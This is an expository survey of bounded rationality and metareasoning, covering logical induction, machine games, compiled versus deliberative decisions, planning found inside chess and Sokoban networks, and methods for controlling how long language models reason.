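E[U] is the expected utility of choosing according to p. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all options of p·ln(p/p₀), which is zero when p equals p₀ and grows as p moves away from p₀. A larger constant β means a smaller penalty for departing from the default.

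A slightly higher probability for option x changes this total at a rate of U(x) − (1/β)·(ln(p(x)/p₀(x)) + 1). At the best p, the rate must be the same for every option, because otherwise the agent could gain by shifting probability from one to another. It follows that ln(p(x)/p₀(x)) equals βU(x) plus a constant, so:

p(x) is proportional to p₀(x) · exp(βU(x))

When two options have utilities of 1 and 0 and equal default probabilities, the agent chooses the better one with probability 0.5 at β = 0, 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 5. As β grows further, the agent's behavior approaches that of an expected-utility maximizer. At any finite β it sometimes takes the worse option, which a perfectly rational agent never does.

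A simple random search produces the same probabilities. The agent draws an option from p₀ and accepts it with probability exp(β(U − U*)), where U* is an aspiration level, usually the highest utility possible. If it rejects the option, it draws another. This resembles satisficing, except that the agent may accept an option that falls below the aspiration level.

Ortega and colleagues simulated this search on a million options, whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. For options like these, the formula implies that the agent inspects about 19 at β = 10 and gets an average utility of 0.89. At β = 20 it inspects about 39 and gets 0.95. These figures would be the same for a billion options with the same spread of utilities, while an exhaustive search would have to inspect all billion to raise the utility from 0.95 to 1. Several processors can also inspect options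 at once, and the random order protects the agent from an adversary who puts the worst options first.

In a random search, the penalty on information rises with the amount of computation but isn't proportional to it, because the information grows with the logarithm of the number of draws. Suppose an agent with no useful default has to find the one good option among a thousand. If rejected options can come up again, it needs about 1,000 draws, and the penalty applies to ln 1,000 = 6.9 units of information. With a million options, it needs about a million draws, and the penalty applies to 13.8 units. The work grows a thousandfold while the penalty only doubles.

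Outside random search, the amount of information used no longer tracks the amount of computation. Suppose one option pays if a certain binary digit of π is 1, and the other pays if it is 0. Moving from even odds to certainty takes at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 units of information, whether the digit is the tenth or the 10¹⁰⁰th, which no machine is likely ever to compute. A program that always returns the first item on a list of a million runs in a single step but would count as using 13.8 units. Random search avoids such cases only because Ortega and colleagues assume that evaluating an option always takes the same number of steps.

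Researchers do not agree on how to interpret the quantities in the theory. The formula seems a reasonable model of an agent that tries options drawn from its habits. Using it to measure a machine's running time would require separate evidence for each kind of problem.

### Games between limited players

When agents reason about one another, one agent's limits change what is best for the others. In Abraham Neyman's result on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players can sustain cooperation because each is a finite automaton with a limited number of states. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, doubt that this explains why people cooperate, because the strategies in such equilibria are complicated and need large automata. They build instead on Ariel Rubinstein's 1986 model, in which players choose automata of any size but are penalized for each state.

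In a machine game, as Halpern and Pass define it, each player chooses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a program. The machine receives the player's private information and outputs an action. A complexity function assigns a number to each run, which can represent running time, memory or the length of the program. The player's utility depends on everyone's information, everyone's actions and everyone's complexity:

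Uᵢ = E[uᵢ(information, actions, complexities)]

A set of machines is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise their own expected utility by switching to a different machine. The players still maximize expected utility, but they choose programs, and the computing resources a program uses are part of the outcome.

In their opening example, a single player receives a large random odd number and is asked whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. In ordinary game theory, computation is free, so the player should test the number, however long it is. In a machine game, the player should decline if the test would cost more than $1. Guessing is worse than declining. About 3% of odd numbers near 2¹⁰⁰ are prime, so a player who always answered "composite" would lose about $27 on average.

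For any particular number, some machine prints the right answer without doing any calculation. If the number is prime, for example, a machine that always prints "prime" is correct. Halpern and Pass therefore compare machines by their average performance over all the numbers the player might receive. Russell and Subramanian also compare programs over a whole task environment, but they fix the machine that runs the programs instead of penalizing computation.

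A penalty for using memory can also explain cooperation. Suppose two players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma each get 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player −5. Each plays tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other's last move. The only profitable deviation is to defect in the last round for an extra 2 points, which requires counting the rounds. If each round counts for 10% less than the one before, the extra 2 points are worth about 0.24 in a game of 20 rounds and 0.00005 in a game of 100. In the longer game, even a tiny penalty for the memory needed to count makes tit for tat an equilibrium. But if remembering the opponent's last move were also penalized, a player facing tit for tat would do better to cooperate unconditionally, and tit for tat would no longer be an equilibrium.

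Some machine games have no equilibrium. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probabilities. Suppose randomizing carries a slightly larger computational penalty than always making the same move. Whatever the opponent does, some single move earns at least as much on average as randomizing and has a smaller penalty, so neither player randomizes in equilibrium. But if each player sticks to a single move, at least one of them can gain by switching to another. Halpern and Pass prove that equilibria exist under certain conditions, for example if randomizing carries no penalty.

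Their framework has two larger weaknesses. First, it assumes that the players already know the penalty for using each machine and can find the best one without any penalty for the search. The players therefore solve the problem that bounded optimality leaves to the designer. Second, an analyst who can choose the penalties freely can justify any strategies that a machine can compute by heavily penalizing every other strategy. Halpern and Pass reply that people do keep strategies they know to be inferior because switching takes effort. That is plausible, but, like resource-rational analysis, it needs an independent measure of the penalties.

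### Logical induction

A player who hasn't tested a number may want to assign a probability between 0 and 1 to its being prime. Strictly speaking, probability theory doesn't allow this, because any sentence that follows from the axioms of arithmetic must have a probability of 1, however long the proof. In 1967 Leonard Savage pointed out that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that estimates made with limited computation cannot be expected to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation too. It also criticizes Halpern and Pass, among others, for still assigning probabilities to the results of unfinished computations.

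Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replace the laws of probability with a weaker requirement. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.75 means that the reasoner will buy or sell shares at 75 cents. The requirement uses these definitions:

- A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day, that give every sentence in a formal language a price between 0 and 1.
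- A deductive process is a computable list of proved sentences, which is finite on any day and never loses a sentence.
- A trader has a strategy for each day, which sets how many shares to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices up to that day. The trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out the strategy for day n in a time that grows only polynomially with n.
- A trader's plausible worth on day n is the value of its cash and shares under any assignment of true and false that is logically consistent with the sentences proved so far, using only the rules for "and", "or" and "not".
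- A trader exploits the market if its plausible worth, over all days and all such assignments, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

For example, suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and the proof appears on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day has spent $4.50 by day 9 and, as far as anyone has proved, could lose all of it. From day 10 on, every share is known to be worth $1, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. The market is therefore not a logical inductor. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If A costs 20 cents, B costs 30 cents, and a proof shows that at least one of them is true, ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

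The strategies must be continuous because some sentences refer to the market. One such sentence is true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader who bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more would profit at every price. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must make no trade at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists by constructing one. Their algorithm lists all efficiently computable traders, caps each one's losses, and combines them into a single trader, giving later ones ever smaller weights. On day n, it tries sets of prices until it finds one at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. These gains add up to less than $1, so no trader in the combination can exploit the market.

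Many desirable properties follow from this one requirement. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, a logical inductor's probability that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10% as n grows. It learns to assign high probabilities to the sentences in any efficiently listed series of theorems, often long before the proofs appear. In the limit, its probabilities obey the laws of probability.

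The requirement guarantees very little about any particular day. A logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on a finite number of days, so it could price "1 + 1 = 2" at zero for the first million days. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can take any provable sentence and any margin, such as $0.01, and return a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is known to be impossible. They say their algorithm is inefficient and does not decide what to think about. *ARCHES* adds that the theory gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do, and no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need.

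### Bounded inductive rationality

Logical induction covers beliefs, and turning those beliefs into choices is difficult because an agent never observes what its rejected options would have paid. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, therefore apply a similar idea to choices directly. In each round t, an agent chooses from a finite set of options, states an estimate eₜ of its reward, and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a rival adviser that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward hₜ. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, relative to a class of hypotheses, if it meets two conditions:

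- It does not overestimate. For any positive number, however small, the average of eₜ − rₜ over all rounds so far eventually stays below that number.
- It covers every hypothesis in the class. Either the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in only finitely many rounds, or the agent has tested it by following its recommendations, and the sum of rₜ − hₜ over those tests falls without limit as one goes through the rounds in which the hypothesis promises more.

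An agent may keep ignoring a hypothesis that predicts more reward than the agent expects only if that hypothesis keeps failing the agent's tests. The class of hypotheses usually contains every hypothesis that a program can compute within some time limit, which may grow with t.

Suppose that in each round the agent can either take a known sum x or bet on a distant binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and predicts a reward of exactly x. This is always correct, so the agent's estimate must be at least x in all but finitely many rounds. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and predicts an average reward of at least 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average and the hypothesis passes its tests, so the estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same argument works for any value below 0.5. Since the agent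 must not overestimate its reward, it has to earn the larger of x and 0.5 on average. If x alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent has to average 0.55, which requires betting in nearly every round where x is 0.4 and taking the sum in nearly every round where x is 0.6.

The definition implies a guarantee against exploitation, though it doesn't mention exploitation. If one option is sure to give at least a certain reward in each round, and an efficient program can identify the option and the amount, the agent will receive at least that much on average in the long run.

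Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, up to that wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins, until it can no longer afford to bid that much. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit, so it can always eventually afford another test. Outside trivial cases, the agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it cannot run within the same time limit.

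The theory also covers decisions that depend on the agent's own program. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program takes the first option and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew all the consequences of its own program would know which option it was about to take and see that the other paid more, so no choice is consistent with that knowledge. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns from its tests that the second option pays nothing when taken, and comes to take the first almost always.

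Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although each tries to maximize only its reward in the current round. If both test defection in the same rounds, each finds that defecting brings a low reward. Cooperation is not guaranteed, since the theorem also allows many other outcomes.

As with logical induction, the guarantees are about the long run, and the agent may choose badly in any finite number of rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory can determine how best to spend ten hours of computing on a given problem, or what odds to accept on an unproved conjecture. Bounded optimality does define a best program for those ten hours, but only for a given distribution of problems. An inductive agent needs no such distribution, and there is a general recipe for building one. But it has to learn from its mistakes, which works only if it can recover from them.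 In an intensive-care unit, a hypothesis might recommend withholding the ventilator and predict an excellent result. As long as its predictions exceeded the agent's own expectations, the agent would have to keep testing it on patients, and each death would be treated as one low reward in an endless series.

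## Replacing deliberation with precomputed responses

An agent that starts reasoning only when a problem arises loses time when delay can do harm. Its designer can do some of the reasoning beforehand and store the result as a fast response, a technique AI researchers call compilation. Examples include the default response in Horvitz's intensive-care system and Hansen and Zilberstein's table of stopping decisions. Stored responses take up memory and usually depend on only some of the evidence that a full calculation would use.

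### When a table beats a calculation

*The Compilation of Decision Models* (Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz, 1989; online 2016) compares the two approaches for a simple diagnosis. A system must decide whether to treat a patient for a disease that it cannot observe directly. Each piece of evidence has a weight, which is the logarithm of how much more likely that evidence is if the patient has the disease than if not. If the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the patient has the disease, the system can add up their weights and treat the patient if the sum exceeds a threshold, which depends on the utilities and on how common the disease is.

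A system that computes adds up the weights of all m pieces of evidence when the patient arrives. A system that compiles uses only n of them. Its designer works out the best action for each of the 2ⁿ possible combinations and stores the actions in a table. Computing is the better design if:

r · (EV₁ − D₁) − k·m ≥ r · (EV₂ − D₂) − k·2ⁿ

EV is the expected value of the decisions, and D is the harm done by delay. The number 1 marks the quantities for computing, and 2 marks those for the table. The factor r converts the value of one case into the value of all the cases in the system's lifetime, and k is the price of memory.

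Suppose half of all patients have the disease, and a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. One test is right 90% of the time and three others are right 70% of the time. The strong test has a weight of 2.20 and each weak one 0.85, so the weak tests outweigh the strong one only if all three contradict it. Adding up all four weights gives the right decision in 91% of cases. A two-entry table based on the strong test alone gives the right decision in 90%. Ignoring memory, the table is better if the extra delay from the full calculation lowers utility by more than 0.01.

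A table for all four tests would also reach 91%, but it would need 16 entries, and each further test would double that number. Heckerman and colleagues therefore add one piece of evidence at a time, choosing the one that raises the net value most, and stop when none raises it. They admit that this can stop too early, and suggest looking more than one piece ahead. They also consider decision trees, which use a piece of evidence only where it could matter given the earlier results.

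How well a table works depends on how the weight is spread over the evidence. When a few pieces of evidence were strong, a table covering about 16 pieces lost less than 1% of the value of the full calculation. At one bit per entry, that table fits in 8 kilobytes. When most pieces were weak, the table had to cover about 50 to do as well, which would take 2⁵⁰ bits, or about 140 terabytes. The full calculation stores only a few numbers for each piece. Heckerman and colleagues assumed these distributions of weights and had not yet checked them against real medical data, but the table grows exponentially with the number of pieces under any distribution.

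### Execution architectures

A program can also do part of its reasoning in advance and leave the rest for later. Russell (1989), in *Execution Architectures and Compilation*, sorts an agent's knowledge into classes that range from fully declarative (plain facts) to fully compiled. An execution architecture combines some of these classes to produce a decision. According to a chapter summary by Furcy (1999), Russell and Wefald distinguished four such architectures in their 1991 book. The uncompiled one uses three types of knowledge and the principle of maximizing expected utility. The most compiled agents are purely reactive. They match what they perceive against stored rules and take the action given by the matching rule.

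The emergency ward example illustrates different degrees of compilation. Without compilation, the program infers the patient's condition from the symptoms, predicts what each treatment would do, and calculates each treatment's expected utility. If the designer stores the expected utility of each treatment for each set of symptoms, the program only has to compare numbers. If the designer stores the best treatment for each set of symptoms, the program only has to look it up.

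The program that stores treatments is faster but harder to update. Suppose ventilators run short, so that using one on a patient who doesn't need it becomes more harmful. Updating the uncompiled program requires changing only one utility. In the program that stores treatments, any entry might now be wrong, and a programmer can't tell which from the entries alone, because they no longer contain the reasons for each choice.

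Compilation can be approximate, since rules with complicated conditions take up space and are slow to match. Furcy describes how an agent can use rough rules as defaults and override them with more precise ones if time permits. Russell and Wefald's main claim in the chapter is that a bounded-optimal agent should use all four architectures, both for reasoning about the world and for metareasoning, because some parts of a complex environment are much more regular than others. This is a plausible design argument, but it is not a theorem. Russell had cautiously proposed in 1989 that systems able to learn, use and convert all the types of knowledge "may be able to achieve" more competence, efficiency and flexibility at once.

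### Continual computation

A designer who compiles a table has to guess which cases will come up, but a running system often has better information about its next problem and may have time to spare. In *Models of Continual Computation*, Horvitz (1997) proposed using the idle time between problems to prepare for the ones likely to come next.

Suppose the next problem will be X with probability 0.7 or Y with probability 0.3, and each takes 10 seconds to solve. Without preparation, the user waits 10 seconds. If the system spends 10 idle seconds solving X in advance, the user waits only when the problem is Y, so the average wait falls by 7 seconds to 3. Spending the idle time on Y instead saves an average of 3 seconds, and splitting it evenly saves 5.

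If a problem will arise with probability p, each idle second spent on it shortens the expected wait by p seconds. Horvitz (2001), in *Principles and applications of continual computation*, proves that the system should therefore work on the most likely problem until it is solved, then on the next most likely, and so on until the idle time runs out. The size of the problems doesn't matter, so the system should start with the more likely of two problems even if it takes ten minutes and the other takes one second. The system only has to rank the problems by likelihood and doesn't need their exact probabilities.

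The order can change if some delays do more harm than others. If each second of waiting does three times as much harm for Y as for X, an idle second spent on Y is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and one spent on X is worth 0.7, so Y comes first. For anytime algorithms with diminishing returns, the system should work on whichever problem gains the most expected value from the next moment of computation. Suppose the rate of improvement halves with every 10 seconds of work and is otherwise the same for both problems. The system should then start on X and switch to Y after about 12 seconds, when continuing on X is worth no more than starting on Y.

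These simple rules hold only under certain conditions. The first one assumes that half-finished work is still useful when the problem arrives. If the system had to start from scratch, a short problem it could finish might be worth more than a long one it couldn't. The rule also values each problem separately. Suppose X has probability 0.4, and Y and Z have 0.3 each but begin with the same 10 seconds of work. Those 10 seconds are useful with probability 0.6, so they should come before X, although X is the most likely problem. Shahaf and Horvitz later studied such shared subtasks in *Investigations of Continual Computation*. Horvitz acknowledges that allocating idle time is intractable in general, and his theorems identify the cases in which a simple local choice is still optimal.

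### Chess without explicit search

A table of precomputed moves cannot cover chess, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that nobody has seen before. A neural network can also respond to new positions, so training one is a way to compile reasoning without listing every case. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of a chess program's search a trained network could replace.

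"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict a chess engine's evaluations of moves. The training data came from Stockfish 16, the strongest engine at the time, which searched each legal move for 50 milliseconds in positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the probability of winning. The largest network has 270 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, which is about one for every 57 estimates. To play, the program has the network rate every legal move and picks the one with the highest rating, without generating any positions further ahead.

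Against humans in fast online games, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that humans resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Their own tournament and a set of 10,000 puzzles allow a comparison with engines that search:

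| Program | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network alone | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network alone | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, with search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | 2711 | 99.8% |

AlphaZero and Leela combine a learned judgement of positions with Monte Carlo tree search, here with 400 simulations per move. Search adds 478 rating points to AlphaZero's value network and 440 to Leela's. By the usual rating formula, a player with a 440-point lead is expected to score about 93%. The transformer is rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish that provided its training data. Training can evidently store much of what search finds, but adding some search still improves even a good stored judgement considerably.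 Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close the gap.

The network also rates each position afresh, without a plan, which is a weakness typical of stored responses. In a won position, several moves may all get the top rating, and the program can switch between different ways of winning without completing any of them. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by using Stockfish when the top five moves all had a predicted win rate above 99%, so the program that played online sometimes relied on search.

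The experiment also does not show that the network saves time. Ruoss and colleagues call their models impractically slow for computer chess tournaments. Producing the training estimates took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor, enough time for Stockfish to analyse about 500 million positions. Even if running the network required no computation, it would have to play a very large number of games before the compilation saved any.

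### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A program that never generates future positions might still consider future moves within its network's calculation. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in the network that proposes moves for Leela. The network is a 15-layer transformer that handles the 64 squares separately enough for researchers to examine what it computes about each one. It learned from searches by an earlier model, so it too is a product of compilation.

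Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. The solution to each has at least three moves: the player's move, the reply, and the player's next move. They report three kinds of evidence that Leela's choice of the first move depends on the third:

- They ran the network on a puzzle but replaced its internal values for one square with those from a slightly altered position. Replacing the values for the square where the third move lands reduced the odds of the correct first move about as much as a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The effect was much smaller for almost all other squares.
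- One component carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Jenner and colleagues set this single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, that was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less.
- A simple statistical model could read the third move from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy. Applied to an untrained copy of the network, the same method managed 15%.

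The first two results matter more because they show that the network uses the information rather than merely containing it. But Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead was likely. Their selection also favoured sacrifices, in which the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the effects were weaker in other puzzles. They followed only one line of play, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives, as a search does.

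Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, finding that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found evidence that it considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

However, look-ahead does not always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the three analyses on "forgotten" puzzles to test whether look-ahead fails or works normally and is then overridden. According to the paper's subtitle, look-ahead is overridden by learned priors, meaning the network's general preferences among moves. This seems to reverse Russell and Wefald's design, in which more careful reasoning overrides rough rules when there is time for it.

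Leela's network runs the same 15 layers on every position and cannot use more. These results suggest that training divided this fixed amount of computation between stored preferences and a short look-ahead. They don't show that this division is the best possible, and it fails on the forgotten puzzles.

### Pacing in Sokoban

Some networks can get more time to compute. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one hasty push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues found that a recurrent network, which carries its internal state from one step to the next, solved more levels if they made it wait at the start of each one. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design and investigated why waiting helped.

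Taufeeque and colleagues' network performs nine layers of computation per step. It learned by trial and error on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes. It got 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box on a target, and lost 0.1 for every step. Nobody programmed it to plan, but a simple statistical model could predict from its internal state where it would push the boxes, with over 90% accuracy 50 steps in advance. When the researchers altered that state, the network often changed its pushes to match.

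Giving the network six extra steps at the start to compute without moving raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with these extra steps, it had otherwise acted greedily before its plan was complete, pushing its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

The network also found a way to get extra time unaided. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, mostly within the first five steps of a level, even though every step costs 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues give several reasons to think that most of this pacing serves to improve the plan:

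- Plans are worse than usual when a circle begins, and they improve about 60% faster during circles than at comparable other times.
- Six enforced waiting steps remove about 75% of the early circles.
- When they trained versions that could stand still at a lower penalty than moving, standing still replaced much of the pacing, while the total time spent on both hardly changed.

A rough calculation shows why training would reward this. Six steps lower the score by 0.6 points. A typical level takes about 30 steps, and a network that has spoiled a level may lose 0.1 points per step for another 90 steps until the time limit. Including the lost reward for finishing, a failed network loses about 19 points. The six steps are therefore worthwhile if they raise the chance of success by about 3 percentage points. That is close to the measured average gain, and pacing only when the plan is poor should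 be worth more. The network behaves as if it had a metareasoning rule for the value of computation, though the rule came from training and nobody has shown that it is optimal.

The balance between stored responses and extra computation also shifted during training. The benefit of extra time appeared within the first 70 million steps. It then grew a little and levelled off on hard levels, but slowly shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network was learning better rules for when to think. It may also have compiled more of the medium levels into quick responses. Either would reduce the benefit of enforced waiting, so the success rates alone can't distinguish between them.

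In 2024 they tentatively concluded that the network does not search in the full sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They found no sign that it assigns a value to each plan. The benefit of extra steps also did not track how much work A* needs for the same level.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of what the network does instead. Parts of its internal state work like maps of the maze. Each direction has one or more maps, and a high value on a square means that a box there will be pushed in that direction. The network marks the first squares of a path next to the boxes and the targets, then extends the paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at each round of computation. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along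 a path and erase its last few squares, so that the network can switch to another route. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

To test this account, the team stopped 59 of these maps from carrying information between steps, which cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other parts of the state cut the rate by only 10.5%. That group is smaller, but stopping 37 randomly chosen maps still cut the rate by 41.3%. The detailed analysis covers one network, but the main findings also held in four others.

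Training stored the small steps from which this network makes a plan, such as how a push moves a box by one square, rather than finished answers. The network combines these steps while it plays. This division between training and play suits the levels it trained on, which were all 10 squares wide, but on a level of 40 by 40 squares, long paths faded before they were complete. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the strength of the path-extending connections by 1.4, the network solved that level without further training.

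## How long a language model should think

A language model gets extra computing time by writing, much as the Sokoban network gets it by walking in circles. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token gives it another round of computation before it has to answer. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before the answer. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) breaks down the cost of running these models on standard tests and reports that the median share of spending on reasoning tokens was 94.7%.

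Someone has to decide when a language model should stop reasoning and answer. Dean, Boddy and Horvitz studied the same problem in the 1980s, but they measured computation in seconds rather than tokens. The simplest control is a thinking budget, which limits the number of reasoning tokens.

### Two questions and one price

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a right answer is worth 1 and a thousand tokens cost 0.02. The table shows a model's accuracy on an easy and a hard type of question, and the net value after subtracting token costs.

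| Tokens | Easy, accuracy | Easy, net value | Hard, accuracy | Hard, net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 2,000 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 4,000 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 8,000 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The best stopping points are 4,000 tokens for the easy question and 8,000 for the hard one. Going from 4,000 to 8,000 adds a penalty of 0.08 and raises accuracy by 0.02 on the easy question and 0.20 on the hard one. Choosing a length for each question gives a total of 0.70 + 0.44 = 1.14, compared with 1.02 for a fixed budget of 4,000 and 1.08 for a fixed budget of 8,000, the best of the four fixed budgets.

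The best length is at least 4,000 tokens for both questions, so the model can start without knowing which one is hard, as long as it can tell by then. The best lengths also depend on the price of tokens. At 0.06 per thousand tokens, they fall to 2,000 and 4,000.

### A reward based on the value of computation

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, put the value of computation into a model's training. Their method, RaM, gives each chain of reasoning z a reward:

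R(z) = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ · l(z)

Here x is the question and y is the correct answer. The first term is the log probability the model assigns to the correct answer after the reasoning, and the second is the same quantity without reasoning. The last term is the number of tokens, l(z), times a per-token penalty γ.

Suppose each token carries a penalty of 0.005 and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 without reasoning. If a chain of 100 tokens raises this probability to 0.8, the gain in log probability minus the penalty is ln 4 − 0.5 ≈ 0.89. If a chain of 300 tokens raises it to 0.9, the net gain is only ln 4.5 − 1.5 ≈ 0.004.

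The training loop has four steps:

1. The model writes four chains of reasoning for each question. In the first round, the prompt includes a few worked examples.
2. The program computes the reward of each chain and subtracts the average for that question.
3. It discards the chains that scored below average.
4. It trains the original model to imitate the remaining chains, and uses the result to write the chains for the next round.

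De Sabbata and colleagues ran five rounds, increasing the number of questions from 1,024 to 4,096. The questions came in equal numbers from four collections: school science, everyday common sense, arithmetic word problems and logical deduction.

Step 2 removes part of the original idea, because the probability of the correct answer without reasoning is the same for all four chains and cancels when the program subtracts the average. The loop still favours chains that end with a high probability of the correct answer in few tokens, but it compares reasoning with answering immediately only if one of the four chains is nearly empty.

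They tested the method on two small models from Meta, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. They compared it with a prompt containing five worked examples and with STaR, an earlier method that trains on every chain that reaches the right answer, whatever its length. The accuracy figures are rescaled averages over the four collections.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
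| Llama-3.2-3B | Worked examples | 34.8% | 262 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RaM | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worked examples | 56.4% | 254 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RaM | 63.5% | 146 |

RaM used 23% fewer tokens than STaR on the smaller model and 32% fewer on the larger one. Its lead in accuracy over STaR is within the margins of error. (The abstract mentions savings of up to 45% across three models, but the tables of results cover two trained models and a largest saving of 42%, against the worked examples.)

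Reasoning less on every question saves tokens, but it isn't metareasoning. To check for this, De Sabbata and colleagues compared how many tokens a model wrote on easy questions, which it could answer without reasoning, and on hard ones. With RaM, the smaller model wrote 50% fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% fewer under STaR. RaM shortened the larger model's reasoning but made it no more selective than STaR did, with a difference of 36% under both methods.

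On a general-knowledge test outside the training data, RaM again used 28% to 36% fewer tokens than STaR. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 27.0% to 29.5% and the larger model's fell from 40.2% to 36.4%, with overlapping margins of error in both cases. The chains in these experiments are a few hundred tokens long, while current reasoning models often write thousands, so the savings may not carry over to them.

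*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar idea to the steps within a chain. It estimates how much each step raises the probability of the correct answer, and puts most of the length penalty on the steps that raise it least. This shortened the reasoning by 64.3% on average, while accuracy rose by 5.7%. The objection to Russell and Wefald's single-step estimates also applies to this method, since a step that only prepares for a later one may look worthless.

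### Training a model to a requested length

Another approach lets the user set how long the model reasons. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published s1, which cuts the reasoning off if the budget runs out and makes the model answer. If the model is about to stop early, s1 adds the word "Wait", which prompts it to continue.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to plan for the requested length instead. They added an instruction such as "Think for 1,500 tokens" to each mathematics problem, with a random number between 100 and 4,000. The model learned by trial and error from this reward, where n is the requested length and m the actual one:

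(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 · |n − m|

A correct answer that misses the requested length by 1,000 tokens scores 0.7. One that misses it by more than about 3,300 tokens scores lower than a wrong answer of exactly the requested length.

The trained model, with 1.5 billion parameters, missed the requested length by about 3% on average in mathematics and by 20% to 40% in other subjects. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, its accuracy was 20 to 25 percentage points higher than that of s1 with the same underlying model. Aggarwal and Welleck attribute much of this gap to s1 cutting the model off in the middle of a step.

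They turned a language model into what researchers in the 1990s called a contract algorithm, one whose running time must be set in advance. The poor results of s1 suggest that an ordinary reasoning model is a bad interruptible algorithm, even though it is easy to interrupt. When interrupted, it often has not yet reached a usable answer.

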